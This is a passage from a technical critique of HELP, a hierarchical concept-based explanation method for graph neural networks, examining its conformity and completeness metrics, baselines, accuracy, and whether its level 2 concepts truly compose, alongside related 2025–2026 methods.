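Jürß and colleagues attribute the deficit to the depth of the layers the concepts come from. GCExplainer takes its concepts from the last of six layers, while HELP's level 1 concepts come from the second and still have to combine into more meaningful ones. This explanation is plausible, but it implies that completeness should rise at level 2, and completeness falls there on both sets of molecules.

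The feature baseline is more damaging. On BBBP, HELP's concepts beat a list of the atoms by only 1.4 points. Jürß and colleagues recommend reading the two scores together, and they mark the best method in each row by the average of the two. By that rule, treating each element as a concept would beat HELP on both sets of molecules, with 89.7 against 82.8 on BBBP and 81.1 against 78.7 on Mutagenicity. But "carbon" is not a useful explanation of a molecule's behaviour. Single elements get a higher average because small pieces come in fewer types, which raises their conformity score.

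In all three rows, DiffPool does worse than HELP on both conformity and completeness, and its completeness is below that of the raw features. On REDDIT-BINARY, HELP reached a conformity of 96.2% and DiffPool 93.0%, but completeness would have taken too much computation to measure, so it's hard to know how meaningful either figure is.

### Merged pieces against whole neighbourhoods

The comparison with GCExplainer is uneven because HELP's conformity scores compare the merged pieces, while GCExplainer's compare whole neighbourhoods, which contain more nodes and therefore vary more. When Jürß and colleagues score HELP's concepts on neighbourhoods in an appendix, level 1 conformity falls from 83.6% to 47.5% on Mutagenicity and from 84.8% to 33.2% on BBBP, though only from 99.8% to 97.3% on the artificial graphs. Scoring on neighbourhoods removes more than half of HELP's lead over GCExplainer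 on the molecular datasets.

Even this comparison isn't equal, because the neighbourhoods differ in size. HELP's level 1 concepts come after two GCN layers, so each node's neighbourhood extends two hops. GCExplainer's concepts come after six layers. GCExplainer lets the user choose the radius, and the paper doesn't state which one it used, but it can be inferred from the score on the circles task, where the network has to tell one circle from two.

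Every node in that dataset gets the same embedding from a GCN, so GCExplainer finds a single concept. At a radius of six, a node's neighbourhood is a chain of 13 nodes if its circle has at least 14 nodes, and the whole circle otherwise. Only the chain is common enough to pass the 10% threshold, so conformity equals the share of nodes in circles of 14 or more. That share is 616/828, or 74.4%, if every graph size from 6 to 40 is equally common, the classes are balanced, and paired circles are equal in size, like the two triangles in the paper's example. The paper reports exactly this score. A radius of two would give 97.1%, five 81.9% and seven 65.7%. A slight imbalance between the classes would move these figures by only about a point, so the radius was almost certainly six.

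In nitrobenzene, an oxygen's two-hop neighbourhood contains four atoms, while its six-hop neighbourhood is the entire molecule. Suppose eleven different compounds of about this size have one NO₂ group each, and a cluster contains exactly the oxygens of those groups. A chemist would call this a perfect concept. The cluster could easily score 100% on two-hop neighbourhoods, but it would score 0% on six-hop neighbourhoods, because each compound has a different type of neighbourhood and no type makes up a tenth of the total.

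GCExplainer's very low scores therefore reflect a radius that few users would choose. Magister and colleagues preferred two hops on BA-Shapes, and Jürß and colleagues note that users of GCExplainer normally tune the radius. GCExplainer's clusters may still be messier than HELP's, but the HELP paper doesn't compare the two at the same radius.

Jürß and colleagues offer a reasonable defence of scoring the pieces. They argue that the choice concerns what a concept is, and that HELP, unlike GCExplainer, can show which nodes belong to it. It is also easier for a reader to examine four atoms than fourteen. But the pieces leave out context that the reader may need. A whole neighbourhood contains everything that influenced a node's embedding, so identical neighbourhoods always produce the same embedding, while identical pieces may not. In the paper's own example, a pair of nodes forms the bottom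 of a house in one concept and the bottom of a triangle in another. Both concepts could have perfect conformity even though their pieces look identical, so Jürß and colleagues recommend drawing a few surrounding neighbourhoods to tell them apart.

Neighbourhoods can also be trimmed using an already trained network. *Explaining Hypergraph Neural Networks* (Su, Duta and colleagues, 2024) does this for hypergraphs, in which one edge can join any number of nodes. It clusters the embeddings as GCExplainer does, picks the node nearest each cluster's centre, and searches that node's neighbourhood for a small part that, fed to the network alone, still produces nearly the same prediction. Unlike conformity, this tests whether the discarded nodes mattered. The method shows only one example per concept, so it reveals little about how varied the rest of the cluster is. Still, GCExplainer with trimmed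 neighbourhoods would have been a fairer baseline for HELP.

### A perfect solution that scores zero

On the circles task, HELP classifies every graph correctly but has a conformity of 0%. The ideal strategy puts all nodes in one concept, which merges each circle into a single piece, so the concept contains circles of many sizes. If the sizes are evenly spread, even the most common size makes up only about 5.6% of the concept, and the formula counts every piece as noise. Jürß and colleagues acknowledge that the score is misleading here. It is also awkward for their case against purity, since they want a concept to be able to include carbon chains of any length. Conformity allows up to ten lengths, but beyond that it penalizes the variety more heavily than purity would.

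HELP's completeness on this task is also odd. At level 1 it is 52.3%, about the same as guessing, although a list that showed whether a graph had one circle or two would identify the class every time. The score is probably calculated by counting nodes before they merge, when the list contains only the total number of nodes. At level 2, where each circle has already become one node, completeness is 100%.

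If so, one of the paper's arguments needs qualifying. Jürß and colleagues say that HELP is preferable to raw features even when their completeness is comparable, because HELP describes a graph with fewer, more meaningful concepts. But at level 1, the decision tree would have received one concept per atom with either HELP or raw features.

### Does HELP match the accuracy of other networks?

Jürß and colleagues report that HELP's accuracy is "almost always" within one standard deviation of the best method. Excluding the circles task, it is within that range on two of four datasets.

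| Dataset | HELP | GCN | DiffPool | ASAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Hierarchical | 99.9 ± 0.2 | 100.0 ± 0.0 | 100.0 ± 0.0 | 96.9 ± 4.8 |
| Mutagenicity | 77.0 ± 2.3 | 80.5 ± 0.7 | 78.7 ± 0.6 | 76.2 ± 1.7 |
| BBBP | 85.0 ± 1.6 | 84.9 ± 3.1 | 82.0 ± 5.6 | 85.2 ± 1.5 |
| REDDIT-BINARY | 88.7 ± 2.2 | 89.1 ± 0.9 | 93.9 ± 0.7 | out of memory |

HELP trails the plain GCN by 3.5 points on Mutagenicity and DiffPool by 5.2 points on REDDIT-BINARY. With only three models per setting, the gap on Mutagenicity could be due to chance. The gap on REDDIT-BINARY is harder to attribute to chance, although HELP roughly matches the plain GCN there. It would be fair to call these results competitive, but they don't establish that HELP provides explanations without lowering performance.

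### Cost, readers and later practice

Computing conformity requires checking whether two pieces have the same structure, and Jürß and colleagues note that no polynomial-time algorithm is known for this problem. To speed up the check, they compute a quick fingerprint of each piece with a Weisfeiler-Leman procedure and run the full test only when fingerprints match. This takes much less computation than the edit distance. Even so, on REDDIT-BINARY they could score HELP and DiffPool on only half of the test set and could not score GCExplainer at all.

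A bigger gap is that the paper includes no study with human readers. Its authors accept that understanding is subjective and that metrics offer limited insight, so they also inspect the concepts directly. A simple, more direct test would have readers study drawings of HELP's and GCExplainer's concepts, then sort unseen examples into them. This would match Xuanyuan and colleagues' standard for an interpretable concept, which is that a person can predict which nodes belong to it. Until someone runs such a test, the claim that HELP's concepts are "easier to understand" is an inference from their smaller and more uniform drawings.

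Two 2026 papers co-authored by Magister and Liò do not use conformity. *Subgraph Concept Networks* also omits purity, because computing the edit distance is infeasible for large subgraphs. It measures completeness for nodes, subgraphs and whole graphs, and adds scores for how firmly and consistently nodes belong to their clusters. Magister and colleagues leave HELP out of their experiments, saying that it is a pooling method whereas theirs is a full architecture. This distinction is weak, because they test a network built around DiffPool, which is also a pooling method.

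Their completeness scores show why the feature baseline should be used more widely. On Mutagenicity, the subgraph concepts scored 56.6% alone and 76.7% with the network's learned importance score for each subgraph added. A plain list of atoms scored 62.1% in the HELP paper. The comparison is rough because the data splits differ, but it suggests that most of the useful information was in the importance scores.

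In *Concept Graph Convolutions*, Magister and Liò (2026) propose computing completeness for whole graphs from a vector that records how often each concept occurs. They present this as new, but the vector holds the same information as HELP's multiset. On Mutagenicity, the completeness scores of all four of their networks fell between 71.4% and 72.5%, too close to distinguish the two networks designed for interpretability from the two standard ones. Magister and Liò judge whether the concepts make sense by looking at them.

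## Do the concepts of successive layers form a hierarchy?

Jürß and colleagues could mean three things when they call HELP's concepts hierarchical. The graph might just get coarser from level to level. The level 2 concepts might be combinations of level 1 concepts that a reader can follow, such as a ring carrying a nitro group. Or the prediction might depend on how the level 1 concepts combine. HELP's algorithm guarantees only that the graph never gets finer. Evidence for the second and third meanings has to come from trained networks.

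### What merging guarantees

Every level 2 piece consists of whole level 1 pieces, so the pieces are nested, but their concepts need not be. K-means groups the level 2 pieces by their embeddings, which depend on each piece's surroundings as well as its parts. Two pieces with the same parts can therefore end up in different concepts, and pieces with different parts can end up in the same one.

After the first pool block, neighbouring pieces always belong to different level 1 concepts, because otherwise they would have merged. The second block can merge them only if its GNN layers make their embeddings similar. The network may learn to do this because the combination matters, but it can also happen automatically. Suppose the first block reduces nitromethane to two connected nodes, a methyl piece with embedding $\mathbf{x}_1$ and a nitro piece with embedding $\mathbf{x}_2$. A GCN layer adds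 up the embeddings of a node and its neighbours, with the weight

$$\tilde{A}_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_i d_j}}$$

where $d_i$ is the number of neighbours of node $i$, plus one for the node itself. Here $d = 2$ for both nodes, so both get $\tfrac{1}{2}\mathbf{x}_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathbf{x}_2$ before the layer applies its learned weights. Identical embeddings always share a cluster, so the two pieces merge whatever the network has learned. A drawing of "methyl plus nitro" at level 2 would then say nothing about what matters for mutagenicity.

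### A dataset with built-in levels

The usual artificial datasets for explaining GNNs, such as BA-Shapes, are node classification tasks and contain no intuitive hierarchy. Jürß and colleagues therefore built Synthetic Hierarchical, in which each graph has a large shape whose corners are small shapes. In their example, the large shape is a house whose five corners are two triangles, a small house and two fully connected pentagons. The network has to predict the large shape and the set of small ones, so the label is (house, {triangle, house, fully connected pentagon}).

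Nodes of a different colour separate the small shapes. Without them, two graphs with different labels could be identical. They also stop HELP from merging two neighbouring triangles into one piece. If it did, the network would have to learn concepts for combinations of neighbouring shapes, and those concepts are harder to interpret. Molecules have no such separators. In biphenyl, a single bond joins two benzene rings, so if all the ring carbons share a concept, HELP merges both rings into one piece.

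At level 2, HELP split the level 1 concept "center of house" into the centres of houses with two connections and those with three, and combined several level 1 concepts into one that the authors describe as "at least 2 neighboring houses". Only the combining resembles building a larger structure from smaller ones. The split produces narrower kinds of the same thing, as "oak" is a narrower kind of "tree", and the extra detail comes from the house's surroundings.

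Some concepts at level 1 were odd, such as one that contained both the centres of small houses and the bodies of pentagons with three connections. Jürß and colleagues read this as an "either/or" concept. They argue that, because completeness is 100%, the two must either have the same effect on the prediction or be distinguishable from the other concepts in the graph. Full completeness shows that the concepts are sufficient for predicting the label, but a reader still has to learn that a single concept stands for two unrelated shapes.

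The perfect completeness at level 1 also limits what we can learn about hierarchy from this dataset. A decision tree could identify the large shape by counting level 1 concepts, with no information about how the pieces connect. This is possible partly because level 1 already separates pentagon bodies by their number of connections. In a large house, the two corners where the roof meets the walls have three connections and the others have two, so these concepts contain information about the large shape. A plain GCN without pooling also classified every graph correctly.

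The results on Synthetic Hierarchical show that HELP can find levels that the dataset's designers built in and marked with separators. This is a sensible first test, because a method that failed it would be hard to trust on molecules. But it can't show that networks form hierarchies when nobody has built them into the data, or even that this network needed level 2 to solve the task.

### Recognisable concepts in real data

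The concepts from real data are stronger evidence that HELP finds meaningful pieces. On Mutagenicity, Jürß and colleagues identified one concept as the NO₂ group and another as aromatic rings, both of which chemists know to affect whether a molecule causes mutations. They also found the hydroxy group and single hydrogen atoms, which are probably irrelevant.

On BBBP, HELP names eight concepts that chemists would expect to matter: one of aromatic rings, one of oxygen atoms, three of nitrogen atoms, and three of carbon atoms near the oxygens and nitrogens. Most of these are close to the raw input, which fits the small advantage that HELP's concepts have over a plain list of atoms on this dataset.

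On REDDIT-BINARY, some concepts are tree-like structures whose users have few neighbours, which suggests a discussion. In others, many users reply to one central user, as in a question-and-answer thread. These shapes are closely related to the two classes the network has to separate.

All of these examples come from level 1. The main text doesn't name any level 2 concept from a real dataset or trace a larger chemical structure back to the smaller ones that form it. An appendix plots the level 2 concepts for all three datasets, and its captions mention hand-written descriptions for BBBP but not for Mutagenicity. An obvious example would have been an NO₂ group and an aromatic ring combining into a nitroaromatic group. Without such an example, the chemical evidence supports the claim that HELP finds functional groups, but not yet the claim about how they compose.

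### The level 2 scores

On both sets of molecules, later concepts predict the label slightly worse than earlier ones. They should predict it better if they combine earlier concepts into something more meaningful. The table gives means and standard deviations in percent.

| Dataset | Completeness: level 1 | Completeness: level 2 | Conformity: level 1 | Conformity: level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Hierarchical | 100.0 ± 0.0 | 99.5 ± 1.4 | 99.8 ± 0.4 | 95.0 ± 2.7 |
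| Mutagenicity | 73.7 ± 2.7 | 70.8 ± 2.4 | 83.6 ± 0.3 | 63.5 ± 4.2 |
| BBBP | 80.8 ± 1.4 | 78.3 ± 2.5 | 84.8 ± 1.4 | 57.5 ± 2.0 |
| REDDIT-BINARY | infeasible | infeasible | 96.2 ± 0.4 | 76.0 ± 11.0 |
| Circles | 52.3 ± 0.0 | 100.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | not reported |

With only three models per setting, the falls of 2.9 and 2.5 points in completeness could be due to chance. But there's no sign of a rise, and on BBBP the level 2 concepts do slightly worse than the raw list of atoms, at 79.4%. DiffPool's concepts reach 77.1% on BBBP, although Jürß and colleagues consider them meaningless because DiffPool treats everything as the same concept.

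Conformity falls much further. At level 2, it measures whether the pieces assigned to each concept share a few common combinations of level 1 concepts. On BBBP, an average of 42.5% of a concept's pieces have a combination too rare to pass the 10% threshold. Conformity also falls in the versions of HELP with global clustering and hyperplane gradients, where it lies between 53.4% and 60.0% at level 2 on the molecules.

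Some of the fall is an artefact of the metric. With 20 level 1 concepts, a piece made of two neighbouring nodes can have 190 different combinations of concepts, and at most ten can pass the threshold. Near-duplicate concepts make this worse. BBBP has three concepts for nitrogen atoms, so a structure with one nitrogen could count as three different types. A chemist might see more order at level 2 than the score reflects, but the paper doesn't include examples that would show it.

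Jürß and colleagues acknowledge that they expected completeness to rise, and offer two reasons why level 2 concepts could still be more meaningful. One is that merging can help later layers without adding information about the label. A pair of carbon atoms gives little more information about a molecule than a single carbon does, but a GNN needs fewer layers to detect a ring made of pairs. This could explain why completeness stays the same, but not why it falls. The explanation also fits level 1 better than level 2, because only two GNN layers remain after level 2.

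Their other reason is that pooling leaves fewer nodes, so each concept has to carry more information to keep completeness constant. This could plausibly lower completeness, since a count of a few large pieces contains less detail than a count of many small ones. But it probably isn't the whole explanation, because in *Concept Graph Convolutions*, Magister and Liò measured completeness after each layer of networks that never merge nodes, and it still declined slightly with depth on Mutagenicity and Reddit threads.

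The circles task is the exception, because completeness rises to 100% once each circle is a single node. This shows how useful merging can be, but level 2 doesn't combine smaller concepts into a new one, since each of its pieces is the same circle as before.

The level 2 scores also undermine the authors' view that GCExplainer has higher completeness because it uses the last layer. GCExplainer's lead grows at level 2, from 3.8 to 6.7 points on Mutagenicity and from 5.2 to 7.7 on BBBP. Running GCExplainer on the second and fourth layers of the plain GCN would separate the effect of depth from that of pooling.

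### What the classifier reads

Even if the level 2 concepts were clear, that would not show that the prediction depends on them. HELP uses concept labels only to decide which nodes to merge, and the classifier's only input is the sum of the final embeddings.

Suppose two molecules have each shrunk to one node, with embeddings 0.10 and 0.50, and the boundary between the "low" and "high" concepts is 0.55. Both nodes are "low", so the molecules have the same explanation. But if the last layers leave the embeddings unchanged and the classifier's cutoff is 0.30, the molecules get opposite predictions.

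The completeness scores suggest that something like this may happen in practice. HELP's accuracy exceeds the completeness of its level 2 concepts by 6.2 points on Mutagenicity and 6.7 on BBBP. Part of the gap may arise because the decision tree is given only how often each concept occurs, not how the pieces connect. The rest would come from information in the embeddings that the labels don't capture.

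The accuracy results don't show that these tasks require a hierarchy either. HELP clearly beats a plain GCN only on the circles task, and Sbicego and colleagues note that hierarchical networks frequently fail to outperform simpler flat ones. A more direct test would replace each embedding with the centre of its cluster and check whether the predictions change. Another would keep the pieces but rearrange the connections between them. One online version of Jürß and colleagues' paper contains a drafting note suggesting that interventions be evaluated for a conference version, but the paper reports no such test.

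HELP proposes replacing the final sum with a variant of a Logic Explained Network. That could make the last step depend on the concepts and let a person correct them, as in the CDM. But the step from level 1 to level 2 would still use averaged embeddings, so a formula over level 2 concepts would not explain how those concepts arose.

*Revealing Combinatorial Reasoning of GNNs via Graph Concept Bottleneck Layer* (Niu, Sun and colleagues, March 2026) uses a simpler readout. It trains a GNN to predict a score for each of a chosen set of concepts, then turns the scores into a prediction with a sparse linear layer, whose weights show how much each concept contributes. The concepts are Weisfeiler-Leman subtrees, which describe a node's surroundings out to a fixed distance. The code for a subtree of height 2 lists the height 1 subtrees inside it, so the composition is exact by definition.

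Niu and colleagues fix this hierarchy in advance, whereas HELP tries to learn one. Their scores also have a familiar weakness, which is that a concept's score depends on how often other concepts occur. The target score for a concept is its count divided by the length of the vector of all counts. If two concepts occur 3 and 4 times and nothing else occurs, their scores are 0.6 and 0.8. If a third concept occurs 12 times, those scores drop to 0.23 and 0.31, although the counts of the first two haven't changed. Niu and colleagues use a language model to learn concept embeddings, but this addresses a different problem, the lack of any similarity between related concepts.

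### Subgraph Concept Networks

Two of HELP's authors, Magister and Liò, returned to the question in April 2026. In *Subgraph Concept Networks*, Magister and colleagues keep the original graph and look for concepts at three levels:

1. GNN layers and the CDM's normalised softmax give every node a concept.
2. A soft clustering divides each node's membership among $K$ subgraphs. For each subgraph, a separate set of GNN layers processes the whole graph again, with nodes and edges weighted by membership. A weighted average then gives each subgraph its own concept.
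3. A small network gives each subgraph an importance score between 0 and 1. The $K$ scores together form the graph's concept, from which the network predicts the label.

Extra training objectives reward firm membership, connected subgraphs, the use of all clusters and consistent clustering across graphs. HELP has no such objectives.

The table gives mean accuracy and completeness in percent over five trained models. The Grid task is to detect a small grid attached to a random graph. The Grid-House task is to tell whether a graph has only one of two attached shapes or both.

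| Dataset | Accuracy | Single node concepts | All subgraph concepts | Subgraph concepts with importance scores | Graph concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 99.4 | 54.1 | 61.6 | 97.6 | 93.6 |
| Grid-House | 89.5 | 51.7 | 57.4 | 82.3 | 69.8 |
| Mutagenicity | 80.5 | 60.4 | 56.6 | 76.7 | 72.8 |
| Reddit-Binary | 91.2 | 61.9 | 59.4 | 88.6 | 86.5 |

HELP is slightly more accurate than three comparison networks on both real datasets. One of those networks, a simpler concept-based network with a DiffPool layer, does no better than guessing on Grid-House. But on the real datasets, all the subgraph concepts together predict the label no better than a single node's concept. Completeness rises only when the importance scores are included.

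Those scores are hard to interpret because nothing in training ties a high score to importance. In one example, the decisive green house has a score of 0.03, the lowest in its graph. The subgraphs on Mutagenicity are also not clearly separated. A node's strongest membership averages only 0.25, compared with 0.10 for an even split among the ten subgraphs. The design makes the prediction depend on the subgraphs more directly than HELP does, but it mostly passes numbers without a fixed meaning between the levels.

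Magister and colleagues write that HELP "does not consider the presence of multiple subgraph concepts" and relies on coarsening instead. This seems to conflict with HELP's results on Mutagenicity, where nitro groups and rings are separate concepts that can occur in the same molecule. They also call their network the first to define different levels of concepts. A direct comparison with HELP would have been valuable, since HELP gives clear boundaries between pieces while their network gives a closer link to the prediction.

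### Tracing concepts through each convolution

Magister and Liò's Concept Graph Convolution, also from April 2026, extracts concepts at every GNN layer without merging any nodes. It mixes a node's ordinary embedding $\mathbf{u}_i$ with its concept values $\mathbf{q}_i$:

$$\mathbf{h}_i = (1-\eta)\,\mathbf{u}_i W + \eta\,\mathbf{q}_i W$$

Training sets the matrix $W$ and the proportion $\eta$. The layer then combines messages from neighbours, using a learned mixture of the graph's structure and attention between concepts, and converts the result back into concept values. A "pure" version drops $\mathbf{u}_i$, so each layer computes its concepts only from the previous layer's. This comes closer than HELP to making composition part of the computation, though the values are still continuous.

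On the artificial node-classification tasks, completeness rose with every layer. On a dataset of random graphs with attached stars, one early concept was a node with exactly two neighbours, and the next layer showed that these nodes connected the same two stars. The progression between layers is clear, but the concept is very rare, since all the examples came from one graph.

Another trace is less informative. For a node at the bottom of a house, the attention weights were 0.48 and 0.34 for its two neighbours in the house and 0.18 for its neighbour in the random base. But all three neighbours had the same concept, and attention made up only a tenth of the mixture. The trace shows which neighbours contributed, but not how their concepts combined into a new one.

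On Mutagenicity, the researchers found the NO₂ group after the second of three layers but not after the third. They suggest that the larger neighbourhood obscured the small group. This is good evidence for HELP's original motivation, because a method that examined only the last layer would have missed the most recognisable concept. It is weaker evidence for a hierarchy, because the NO₂ group disappeared without visibly becoming part of a larger concept.

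### Hierarchies between concepts

Other researchers place the hierarchy between the concepts themselves. *Hierarchical Concept-Based Interpretable Models* introduces a method that splits a trained network's concepts into finer sub-concepts without extra labels. Each sub-concept is a kind of its parent concept, as an oak is a kind of tree. This resembles HELP's split of house centres more than it resembles the assembly of a molecule from functional groups.

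Debot, Barbiero and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Hierarchical Concept Reasoning through Attention-Guided Graph Learning*, link concepts by logical rules. Their model, H-CMR, learns which concepts are the "parents" of others and stores several rules for each child concept, such as "$C_3$ is true if $C_1$ and $C_2$ are true". A neural network predicts the concepts without parents directly from the input. For every other concept, it weights the stored rules and applies them to the parents:

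$$p(C_i = 1) = \sum_k p(\text{rule } k)\cdot \text{rule}_k(\text{parents})$$

If the first rule has a weight of 0.8 and is true, and the second has a weight of 0.2 and is false, the child concept has a probability of 0.8. The model rounds each parent to true or false before applying the rules, so the parent's exact value can't pass hidden information to them. A person who corrects a parent can therefore change its children, and their children in turn. On four image datasets, H-CMR predicted concepts about as accurately as comparable models, and corrections improved its predictions far more than those of a network that predicts each concept separately.

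H-CMR thus makes explicit the dependence that remains uncertain in HELP, but the choice of rule is still opaque. Suppose the two rules for $C_3$ are "$C_1$ is true" and "$C_1$ is false". Whatever the value of $C_1$, one rule makes $C_3$ true and the other makes it false, so the neural network that picks the rule determines the value of $C_3$. Debot and colleagues add a training term that favours rules typical of the data, which should discourage such pairs. H-CMR also learns from examples with labelled concepts, whereas HELP has to discover its concepts in unannotated molecules.
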